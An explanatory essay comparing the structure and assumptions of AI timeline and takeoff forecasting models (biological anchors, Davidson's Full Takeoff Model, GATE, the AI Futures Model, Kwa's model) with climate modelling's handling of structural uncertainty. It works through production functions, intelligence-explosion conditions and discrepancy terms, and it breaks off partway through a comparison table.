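# Structural uncertainty in models of AI takeoff and timelines, and what climate modelling suggests about handling it

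## What these models forecast, and why climate science uses many models

A timeline model forecasts the date at which artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a defined level of ability. A takeoff model forecasts how fast AI will improve once it does much or all of the work of AI research. Both are sets of equations that a modeller runs forward from the present, and some models forecast both. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts the history of this approach. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the human brain and predicted human-level AI for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra built a far more detailed model on a similar comparison and got a median date of 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson's model added a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

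These forecasts have changed a lot. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in that year. When the group rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median date for the full automation of coding moved three to five years later. It attributes most of that shift to a change in how it modelled AI's effect on AI research, and less to new evidence about AI. Eleven months later, the dates moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The biggest single reason was the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI progress at Anthropic is already 1.7 times as fast as it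 was historically. Even the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, had given that less than a 4 percent chance.

So new facts can move these dates, and so can new equations. Nobody knows the right equations for this process.

### Inputs and outputs

The main inputs are computation, researchers and software progress. Computation means the chips a company uses to train AI and run experiments. Researchers are the people who design those experiments and write the code, plus whatever AI adds to their work. Software progress means better algorithms, which reach the same result with less computation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes Davidson's model as needing numbers for falling hardware costs, gains in training efficiency, and the rate at which AI can substitute for human researchers.

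A model with this feedback runs in small time steps. Each step adds new chips, converts the combined effort of people and AI into better software, and calculates how capable the resulting AI is. That capability counts as extra research effort in the next step. Progress speeds up if the extra effort is large and good ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, and slows down if ideas get harder to find faster than the effort grows.

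To add up hardware and software, modellers use *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose a company trains a new system with four times the computation of the last one, using algorithms that need half as much computation for the same result. Its effective compute has gone up eightfold. (Fourfold is a realistic figure for the hardware part: Sarma and colleagues report that training computation for leading systems has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010.)

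Effective compute depends on some measure of ability, because to say that one algorithm is twice as efficient as another, you need a way to tell when two systems are equally capable. The AI Futures Project now uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points. But the group wrote in August 2026 that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught".

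Each run of a timeline model produces a set of dates for milestones and the gaps between them. The most important milestone here is the *Automated Coder* (AC), an AI so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028.

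An Automated Coder (AC) does not fully automate research, because someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. The group calls this skill research taste and models it separately. A takeoff forecast estimates the time from AC to a later milestone. In December 2025, with forecaster Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26 percent chance that superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) would follow AC within a year, and a 43 percent chance within three years.

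### Measuring the distance to an Automated Coder

Effective compute is an input, so a forecast of it is not enough to predict when AI will be able to replace engineers. Modellers also need something they can measure today and extrapolate to that milestone.

One candidate is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. METR introduced the measure in 2025 and usually sets the rate at 50 percent. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the leading systems doubled about every seven months, and Sarma and colleagues note that the trend may since have sped up. In December 2025, METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 160 hours, a month of full-time work, after five doublings, which would take almost three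 years.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the time horizon will come more easily than the last, and this disagreement can lead to very different forecast dates.

For this reason the group now prefers *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers' coding work. The milestone is easier to place on this scale, but it still takes a guess, because uplift describes engineers working with AI and the milestone is about AI working without them. Kokotajlo's guess is that the milestone corresponds to an uplift of 20x.

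But uplift is hard to measure. AI Futures Project reports that a METR study found an uplift of between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4x, but employees may well overestimate their uplift. In an earlier METR trial, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools worked 19 percent slower than without them but believed they had worked 20 percent faster. Kokotajlo settled on an estimate of 2x for August 2026.

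### Monte Carlo simulation

A single run of a model means little when so many of its numbers are uncertain. The group's simplest model shows why. It has only three parameters (the numbers a modeller has to fill in) and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median values are 2x uplift today, a five-month doubling time, and 20x uplift at the milestone. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

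With the other inputs unchanged, the same calculation gives autumn 2027 if the Anthropic survey is right that today's uplift is already 4x. It gives spring 2030 if the uplift is 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest believable value.

*Monte Carlo simulation* does this systematically. The modeller gives each parameter a range of values, with some more likely than others. A computer draws a random value for each parameter, runs the model and records the date the milestone is reached, then repeats this thousands of times. The recorded dates form a distribution. Half the runs reach the milestone before the median date, and the share that reach it before 2030 is the model's probability that it happens before 2030. In August 2026, the full model gave a 70 percent probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, using the parameters of Brendan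 Halstead, another of the group's forecasters.

Such percentages are easy to overinterpret, for two reasons. First, the parameter ranges are partly judgement. AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values rest on data and "the rest are intuitive guesses". Second, the random draws change the parameter values but not the equations. Every run of the three-parameter model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so if that assumption is wrong, the error affects every run, even if there are ten thousand.

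### What a climate model is

Climate scientists have faced a related problem for decades, but they start from a much better position because the core equations in their models come from physics. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid of boxes, often around 100 kilometres across, and calculates in short time steps how air, water and heat move between them. Its equations conserve mass, energy and momentum, and winds and currents follow the laws of fluid dynamics. Modelling groups cannot choose these laws, which would also hold in a warmer climate.

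Many important processes are smaller than a box, though. A cloud may be a kilometre wide, so a model with 100-kilometre boxes cannot calculate it from the fluid equations. Modellers instead use a *parameterisation*, a simplified formula that estimates the effect of a small process from the average conditions in the box. One such formula might estimate how much of a box is covered by cloud from its average humidity and temperature. Physics constrains these formulas but doesn't fully determine them, and different groups write different ones. *Uncertainty*, a primer from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), gives this as a reason why models based on the same basic laws of physics produce different results from the same starting conditions and greenhouse gases.

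The differences can be large because some of these processes feed back on warming. Low clouds reflect sunlight, so if they thin as the planet warms, more sunlight gets through and warms it further. A model whose formulas thin the clouds a lot will therefore project more warming than one whose formulas barely change them. Models are usually compared by their *climate sensitivity*, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses published climate research for governments, estimated that the real planet's sensitivity is likely between 2.5 and 4 °C.

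Models with different parameterisations can match past weather records equally well and still predict different futures, so those records cannot settle which model to believe. The University of Toronto's *Climate Model Uncertainty* calls this problem equifinality. Climate scientists therefore began running many models and using the differences between the results as a rough measure of how much the choice of model matters.

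Climate modellers also state what their results are conditional on. Nobody can calculate how much carbon dioxide people will decide to emit, so modellers take a set of possible emission pathways and report what would follow from each. The AI Futures Project took a similar approach in August 2026. Its forecasters had been unclear, even among themselves, about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The dates are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a law that paused AI development would not prove them wrong.

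### RAND's comparison

Sarma and colleagues compare the two fields directly in a 2026 review published by RAND, a policy research organisation. (Language models drafted most of the text, under human direction and checking.) They argue that AI forecasting based on computation "more closely resembles early-stage climate projection" than a mature field such as weather forecasting. The stakes are high, scientists understand the underlying dynamics poorly, and the events in question are too rare for forecasters to learn from their errors. Single teams or individuals build the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions.

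In their review, Sarma and colleagues call for independent stress-testing, with scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling, intelligence forecasting or macroeconomic projection. This would include replicating the main models, building rival ones on different structural assumptions, trying to construct scenarios in which a forecast fails, keeping a shared record of each model's assumptions, and checking predictions against events. They want the institutions that do this work to be independent of the companies whose future is being forecast.

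This advice is sensible, and most of it doesn't depend on the analogy with climate. The analogy is also weaker than it looks, because AI models have no agreed core like the physics in climate models. Even early climate models included conservation laws, so groups that disagreed about clouds still agreed about most of the surrounding physics. An AI model is more like a climate model made entirely of parameterisations. For example, the equation in Davidson's model that turns research effort into software progress comes from growth economics, and no law of nature requires it to keep its form once AI does the research.

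Access to data is a further obstacle. Climate scientists can test one another's models against public temperature records, but a few companies hold the best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outside modellers have to check the 1.7x figure behind the latest forecasts largely without that evidence.

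Climate science built its methods for comparing and testing models around a core of accepted physics. What would equally rigorous testing involve in a field where no one knows the governing equations?

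## What the main AI models assume and where they differ

Most of the main models of AI takeoff and timelines set a level of effective compute at which AI can do some defined job, then estimate when AI will reach it. They differ in how they set that level, how much research they assume AI takes over on the way, and how much they assume extra research effort helps when the supply of chips is fixed.

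### How much ability is enough

For the 2020 biological anchors model, Ajeya Cotra used estimates of the human brain's computation to work out how much it would take to train a comparable system, then looked for the year in which effective compute would reach that amount. AI does no research in this model, so better AI cannot bring the date forward.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) keeps the brain-based requirement for full automation and adds a lower level, at which AI can do 20 percent of the work. The gap between the two levels matters because AI that can do part of the research speeds up progress toward full automation. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, gives a median date of 2045 for AI that could do all cognitive work and a median of 3.6 years for going from 20 to 100 percent. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI that also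 covers investment and the wider economy, sets its requirement in the same way. With GATE's median parameters, the date is 2034.

AI Futures Project thinks the brain comparison has a surprisingly good track record, given how early Moravec and others used it, but argues that benchmark results are now better evidence about how much effective compute AI needs. Its first timelines model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length its builders guessed a superhuman coder would need.

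That model gave some probability to a superexponential trend, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and every later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 5 / 0.1 = 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years, even if AI contributes nothing to research. The argument for such a curve is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, whereas under a plain exponential the time horizon always stays finite. This is a decent reason to expect growth to become superexponential at some point, but much weaker evidence that it has already started to.

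The AI Futures Model replaced this model in December 2025 and at first relied on the time horizon too. Since August 2026 it has offered two other ways to set the requirement, which turned out to give similar dates. The first uses coding uplift. The modeller fits the model's curve of uplift against effective compute to estimates of today's uplift and its growth rate, and the fitted curve then gives the level of effective compute at which AI can do every coding task. The second uses revenue. AI Futures Project finds that the leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it extends that relation to the revenue it would expect of a company that has an Automated Coder. It concedes that revenue also depends on other things, such as profit margins and how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

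Thomas Kwa's model, set out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), starts from a guess that AI could do 25 to 50 percent of AI research tasks in January 2026, rather than from any of these anchors. It then calculates how much effective compute a higher share would take. The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa built it partly because the larger model's dates depend heavily on the time horizon, which Kwa considers too poorly defined to rely on so much.

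### What happens when one input runs short

A *production function* is a formula for calculating output from the amounts of the inputs, which here are labour (from people or AI) and computation. The choice of formula makes little difference while the inputs grow together, but it can make a huge difference if AI suddenly supplies a million times more labour and the number of chips stays the same.

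The simplest option is the *Cobb-Douglas* function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power:

R = L^α × C^ζ

Here R is research output, L is labour, C is computation, and α and ζ are constants. If C is held fixed, adding labour increases research output without limit, though each addition helps less than the last. With α = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour gives ten times the research, and a millionfold increase gives a thousand times.

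A *CES* function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") has an additional parameter, ρ, for how easily one input can stand in for the other:

R = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The constant a is the weight on computation. If ρ is 1, the inputs are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. As labour L grows, for example, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and leaves only the computation term, so research levels off at a^(1/ρ) times C.

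The following figures are for equal weights, with both inputs starting at 1 and computation frozen there.

| Increase in labour | Cobb-Douglas (ρ → 0) | CES, ρ = −0.15 | CES, ρ = −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.9x | 1.4x |
| 100x | 10x | 6.8x | 1.4x |
| 1,000,000x | 1,000x | 46x | 1.4x |
| Unlimited | No limit | 102x | 1.4x |

Davidson uses CES functions throughout the Full Takeoff Model. The AI Futures Model uses one to combine coding labour with computation for experiments, with a median ρ of about −0.15. Kwa uses Cobb-Douglas, the CES case where ρ is zero, which makes progress faster. Kwa asked Eli Lifland why the AI Futures Project hadn't done the same when its estimate was so close to zero, and recalls that Lifland found it implausible that a company with a fixed staff and infinite computation would make infinite progress.

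Kwa doesn't find this so implausible, because a company with infinite computation might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and progress after that could be enormous. METR's note also makes the more practical point that the ratio of labour to computation changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period that matters. The table mostly supports Kwa, since the two formulas nearly agree at 10x and differ by about a third at 100x. The disagreement is mainly about the fastest takeoffs, where the ratio changes the most.

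### Kwa's model in full

The whole model is two equations:

S' = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S' is the rate at which software efficiency S is rising. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the *logistic* function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching either.

| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | Software efficiency | Growing 5x a year in January 2026 |
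| L | Human researchers | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Computation | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |
| f | Share of AI research tasks that AI can do | 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026 |
| α | Returns to labour | α / (α + ζ) is 0.12 to 0.35 |
| ζ | Returns to computation | α + ζ is 0.8 to 1 |
| β | How quickly software gets harder to improve | 0.3 to 1 |
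| v | How quickly automation rises with effective compute | 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks (Kwa writes E_hac) | Follows from f in January 2026 |

Kwa assumes that once AI can do a task, it does the task so fast that nobody waits for it. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, people spend all their time on the remaining 1 − f. Each remaining task gets twice as many people when AI does half the tasks, ten times as many when it does 90 percent, and a hundred times as many when it does 99 percent. This pattern is *Amdahl's law*, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

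The exponent α then reduces the gain to account for the difficulty of using many researchers at once, since ten people seldom find an algorithm ten times sooner than one. Kwa puts α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so a hundredfold increase in labour per task raises research output only 1.6- to 5-fold.

The term S^(1 − β) makes software harder to improve as it gets better. To keep software growing at the same percentage rate, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^β each time S doubles. Each doubling therefore requires 23 percent more effort if β = 0.3 and 100 percent more if β = 1. The form comes from economist Charles Jones's work on growth, and the AI Futures Model also uses it.

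The second equation converts ability into automation, and v determines how much automation rises for a given increase in effective compute. Going from 50 to 73 percent automation requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v), which is between 4.5 and 67 over Kwa's range for v. Going from 50 to 99 percent requires between a thousandfold and a 240-millionfold increase. In January 2026, effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year (5x from software, 2.6x from chips). At that pace, going from 50 to 99 percent would take between a little under three years and seven and a half years.

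AI never does all the research in this model, because the logistic curve never reaches 100 percent. Kwa chose this to be conservative. The AI Futures Model also uses a logistic curve, but sets the ceiling above 100 percent (105 by default) so that AI reaches full coding automation at some finite level of ability. With the default ceiling, the curve reaches 100 percent at the point where an ordinary logistic curve would be at about 95 percent.

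AI Futures Project defends a ceiling above 100 percent because one of exactly 100 percent would leave some important coding tasks that people always do better, which it finds unrealistic. That seems right, but as Kwa notes, the figure of 105 is somewhat arbitrary. On a curve with Kwa's slopes, lowering the ceiling from 105 to 101 percent would delay full automation until effective compute had grown by a further factor of 11 to 860. This problem affects the AI Futures Model when it uses coding uplift, because the level for full automation then depends on the shape of the curve. Its methods based on the time horizon or revenue avoid the problem by fixing that level directly.

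The two models also differ in how far one task can substitute for another. Kwa's model allows no substitution, so more of one kind of work cannot make up for a shortage of another. The AI Futures Model allows slight substitution between coding tasks, using a CES function with ρ = −2. If AI can do effectively unlimited amounts of the automated tasks, this small difference changes the labour multiplier from 1/(1 − f) to 1/(1 − f)^1.5, where f is the fraction of tasks automated. At 90 percent automation, the multiplier is about 32, compared with 10 under Kwa's formula.

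### When software progress accelerates itself

A *software intelligence explosion* is a scenario in which AI improves its own software and makes progress faster and faster, with no new chips. For equations like Kwa's, a few lines of algebra are enough to determine whether this can happen.

Suppose AI does all the research and computation is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much AI work, so labour grows in proportion to S. Replacing L / (1 − f) with S gives

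S' ∝ S^α × S^(1 − β)

and dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate:

S' / S ∝ S^(α − β)

If α is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If α is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

How far the exponent is above zero matters too. Suppose software efficiency is growing fivefold a year when AI takes over. The equation reaches infinite S in about two years if α − β = 0.3, six years if it is 0.1, and more than twelve if it is 0.05. Real software has limits, so growth would slow before then. If the exponent is barely above zero, growth is explosive in the mathematical sense but might look ordinary for a long time.

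Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the same condition as whether the returns to software research are above or below one. In Kwa's symbols, the returns are α / β. Davidson and Tom Houlden built a model around this question in 2025. It starts after AI has automated AI research, so it forecasts takeoff but not when it begins. They judge whether an explosion would happen mainly from how quickly the computation needed for a given performance has fallen in the past.

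These trends come from years when companies were also buying far more chips, so they may not hold if the number of chips is fixed. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, he and James Tillman discuss algorithms that only help at large scale. One of their examples is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the next big improvements also need large scale, AI researchers who can run only small experiments could miss them, however many researchers there are. The returns to labour would then be lower than the historical trend implies.

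In Kwa's model, people always do some of the work, which changes the exponent. The logistic curve gives

1 / (1 − f) = 1 + (C × S / E)^v

Near full automation the 1 hardly matters, so labour per remaining task grows in proportion to S^v. The growth rate of software then scales as S^(vα − β). On Kwa's ranges, v is at most 1/1.5 = 0.67, α is at most 0.35 and β is at least 0.3. The largest possible exponent is therefore

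0.67 × 0.35 − 0.3 = −0.07

At lower levels of automation the exponent is vαf − β, which is smaller still. The model's structure therefore rules out self-accelerating progress, however many Monte Carlo runs are done. Kwa acknowledges this and counts it among the model's conservative assumptions. Software still improves by a factor of between a thousand and ten million by 2035 in most runs, because computation and staff keep growing independently of the feedback loop.

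This result comes mostly from Kwa's ranges for α and β, which nearly rule out an explosion by themselves. Dropping the assumption that AI never does everything would only raise the exponent to α − β, which is at most 0.05 on those ranges. Allowing tasks to substitute for one another as they do in the AI Futures Model would raise it to 1.5vα − β, which also has a maximum of 0.05. In both cases the exponent is positive only if α is very near the top of its range and β very near the bottom, and the other assumptions rule out the few cases that remain. For a model to produce a fast takeoff, AI must improve research in some way other than by adding labour.

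### The AI Futures Model and research taste

In the AI Futures Model, the other way is better research taste, or skill at choosing experiments. The core equation is

S' = T × X × S^(1 − β)

X is the rate at which a company completes experiments, given by the CES function that combines coding labour with experiment compute. T is research taste, which multiplies the value of every experiment.

Taste has to sit outside the CES function for a fast takeoff to be possible. Since ρ is negative, X levels off if coding labour keeps growing while the supply of chips stays fixed. More coding labour then adds almost nothing, and β lowers the growth rate. A fixed supply of chips does not limit taste in this way. If taste grows in proportion to S^m with the chips fixed, the growth rate scales as S^(m − β), which is the earlier condition with m in place of α. The AI Futures Project calls the case where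 m exceeds β a *taste-only singularity*. With β = 0.5, taste would have to improve by more than 41 percent each time software efficiency doubled. Lifland's parameters in December 2025 gave this a 38 percent chance.

The model runs through three stages, all with the same formulas.

In the first stage, AI automates coding, until it reaches the Automated Coder.

The second stage lasts until there is a *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR), an AI whose research taste matches the best human researcher's and which can therefore replace the whole research staff. How long this takes depends on how much coding automation has sped up research, how good AI's taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves. AI replaces the researchers it is better than, and the company's taste is the average across the remaining people and the AI. The effect is small at first because AI starts by replacing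 the weakest researchers.

In the third stage, AI improves itself with no human researchers involved. Simulations of this stage range from superintelligence within months to a fizzle, in which progress has to wait for more chips.

The modellers base their estimates of AI research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, on how much taste varies among people. In December 2025 they assumed that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much out of an experiment as the median researcher, or about 1.5 times as much for each standard deviation. In the model, AI gains the same number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor. An AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about 45 times as much out of each experiment. A survey of twelve people gave this exponential form some support within the human range. Beyond that range it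 is a guess about ideas that no person has had, although the model does put an upper limit on taste.

Research taste is probably the weakest part of the model, and it largely determines how fast takeoff goes. Kwa leaves it out of the smaller model. Kwa thinks early research taste is much the same skill as the planning that coding already involves. Kwa ignores late research taste, and so treats the smaller model only as a timeline model.

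Two changes in August 2026 affected the later stages. AI Futures Project began to simulate training runs, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Previously, a better algorithm in the model immediately improved the AI doing the research, whereas in reality a company has to train a new system with it first. Lifland also raised his estimate of the rate at which AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, after seeing an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo kept his at 3.

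For the November 2026 forecasts, Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model's equations and parameter ranges but discarded every run that didn't show AI speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The team also looked for changes to the model that would explain why this speedup had been so unexpected under it, but came to no strong conclusion.

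The third stage also assumes that AI's ability at AI research can be converted into general ability, with milestones for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and then for superintelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this treats the step from superhuman AI researcher to general expert as just another research milestone. People who expect slower progress often think that other fields will hold AI up, because it will need data that can only be collected there. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research doesn't show whether this will happen. The objection is a good one, and the model's builders call the conversion "very rough". Their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher are better supported than their forecasts for anything after it.

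### Feedback through chips and the economy

The feedback loops described so far involve only software, but the older models also include hardware and the wider economy. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has three CES production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes capital, labour, effective compute, the current level of automation and a general productivity term as inputs. The results determine the amount of capital, computation and automation in the next time step. Better AI therefore produces more goods, some of the proceeds pay for more chips, and hardware research improves the chips. The model also has a "wake-up" date, when investors notice AI's economic potential and begin to spend much more.

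*GATE* makes investment a decision inside the model. Investors decide how to allocate computation based on what AI can already do and what it is likely to earn. They also face *adjustment costs*, meaning that building up capital and computation quickly costs extra. Without these costs, a modelled investor who foresaw full automation could build all the data centres at once.

The models from Kwa and the AI Futures Project instead use a fixed schedule for computation. This is a reasonable shortcut for dates in the next year or two, since new chip factories take years to build. It is less reasonable for a takeoff that lasts five years, because an AI able to do most research would presumably also help to design chips and run factories, and neither model can represent that. The wider models' extra feedback loops require more untested equations, including ones for how investors behave in an economy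 unlike any so far.

The table sets out the choices side by side.

| Model | What fixes the ability needed | How ability becomes automation | How labour and computation combine | Feedbacks included | Full automation possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological anchors (Cotra, 2020) | Computation to train a system comparable to the brain | Not modelled | Not modelled | None | Not modelled; forecasts when the requirement is met |
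| Full Takeoff Model (Davidson, 2023) | Brain comparison | Share of tasks rises from 20% to 100% across a gap in effective compute | CES, in each of three sectors | Software, hardware, investment and output | Yes |
| GATE (Epoch AI, 2025) | Brain comparison | Same approach as the Full Takeoff Model | Task by task, as computation takes over work from people | Software, hardware, investment and output, with adjustment costs | Yes |
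| AI 2027 timelines model (April 2025) | Time horizon of a superhuman coder | No detailed task model; research speeds up as AI improves | Crudely, through the overall speed of progress | Software | Yes, for coding |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | None; starts with AI research already automated | Assumed complete | AI labour grows with software while chips stay fixed | Software | Assumed from the start |
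| AI Futures Model (December 2025, revised August 2026) | Coding uplift, revenue or time horizon | Logistic curve with a ceiling above 100% | CES, with slight substitution between coding tasks | Software, through coding and research taste | Yes |
| Kwa (February 2026) | Estimated share of tasks automated in January 2026 | Logistic curve that approaches 100% | Cobb-Douglas, with no substitution between tasks | Software, through labour only | No |

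## Structural uncertainty and how it differs from uncertain parameters

Structural uncertainty means not knowing which equations, variables and feedbacks a model should contain, whereas parameter uncertainty is about the values of the numbers in a given set of equations. For example, uncertainty about Kwa's choice of a Cobb-Douglas function is structural, while the range of 0.3 to 1 for β expresses parameter uncertainty. If a modeller had the best possible value for every parameter and the right inputs, any systematic error left in the forecast would come from the structure.

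Climate scientists know the distinction well but don't always use it carefully. *Climate nonlinearities* (Cael et al., 2022) says that the field often ignores structural uncertainty because it is harder to quantify. *Is it possible to have confidence in climate information* (de Melo Viríssimo, 2026) argues that "structural uncertainty" has become a broad label with no clear definition, even though differences between models account for most of the uncertainty in climate projections.

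Three other kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse with these two.

| Kind of uncertainty | What is unknown | Example from AI forecasting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | The numbers in the equations | How long the time horizon now takes to double |
| Structure | The equations themselves | Whether later doublings take less time than earlier ones |
| Inputs and policy | What people will decide to do | How many chips companies buy, or whether a government pauses development |
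| Chance | What would differ if history ran again | The year in which someone finds the next transformer |
| Milestone | What exactly the forecast is about | The time horizon an Automated Coder needs |

A vaguely defined milestone can matter as much as anything else in the table. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave dates for two similar-sounding milestones. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116, 69 years later, for full automation of all occupations.

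Chance is mostly missing from the AI models. A climate model produces different weather each time it starts from slightly different conditions, but Kwa's model gives one date for each set of parameters and inputs. Kokotajlo has wondered about giving each year some probability that a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend, which would add chance explicitly.

Whether something counts as an input or as part of the structure also depends on the model. Kwa's model takes the growth of computation as an input, while *GATE* calculates it from its equations.

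### The discrepancy term

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding structural error to the equation that links a model to observations. In the notation of O’Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, it is

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z is an observation, x is the conditions under which someone made it, θ is the model's parameters and η is the model's output. The noise ε covers errors of measurement. The remaining term, δ, is the *discrepancy*, the gap between reality and the model when the parameters have their best values. It is an unknown function of x, so it can be small under some conditions and large under others. (The 2001 version also multiplies η by an unknown constant, as Vaidyanathan, in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, sets out.)

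O'Hagan's example is a machine that turns effort into work. The model is a straight line, work = β × effort, and the true value of β is 0.65. But the real machine loses some work to friction, so its output at effort x is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). O'Hagan fits the straight line to observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4, with no discrepancy term. The estimate of β is 0.562 ± 0.029 with 11 observations and 0.571 ± 0.012 with 91. With unlimited observations, the estimate is exactly 0.565 with no uncertainty, so the modeller becomes certain of a wrong value.

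The fitted line predicts reasonably well near the data and gets worse further away. At an effort of 6 it predicts 3.4 units of work, but the machine produces 3.0. At 20 it predicts 11.3, but the machine produces 6.5. Using the true β would make these predictions worse, because the fitted value partly makes up for the friction missing from the model.

Adding δ helps, but only within the range of the data. O'Hagan represents it with a Gaussian process, a flexible curve that bends to fit the observations. Predictions at an effort of 1.5 are good and improve with more data. At 6, no observations constrain the curve, so the prediction returns to the straight line, with a wide margin of error that may still be too narrow.

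For any value of θ, however implausible, some δ makes the sum match reality perfectly, so even unlimited observations cannot separate the two. Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends calibrating against several outputs or operating conditions at once, and *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) describes a mathematical constraint that makes δ and θ harder to confuse. An AI forecaster could calibrate against several outputs by fitting one model to time horizons, coding uplift and revenue together.

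That would constrain the parameters better, but it would not reveal δ under conditions nobody has observed, such as AI doing all the research at an AI company. Takeoff forecasts are about those conditions, so forecasters need knowledge from outside the data. In the machine example, O'Hagan suggests building into the analysis the knowledge that friction is zero at zero effort and grows from there. Climate scientists can use the conservation of energy, but AI forecasters have much weaker arguments about the shape of the curve.

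### A curve that reaches infinity

The time horizon shows how much can depend on such arguments. The model published with *AI 2027* assigned a probability of 40 to 45 percent to a superexponential trend, in which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last. The builders described this curve only in words. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal worked out the equation in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025).

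Let T0 be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. The time taken by n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

t = T0 × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

Solving this for n, and putting the result into H = H0 × 2^n, gives the time horizon at time t:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

The exponent is negative, so H grows without limit as the bracket shrinks towards zero. The bracket reaches zero at t = T0/α. Mathematicians call this a *finite-time singularity*. With the model's median values, T0 = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the singularity comes after 45 months. The formula gives no meaningful value beyond that point, and when titotal entered a date in 2030, it returned a complex number.

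The following table compares this curve with a plain exponential. Both start from the model's time horizon of 15 minutes (at 80 percent success) and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and neither includes any speedup from AI doing research.

| Months from start | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
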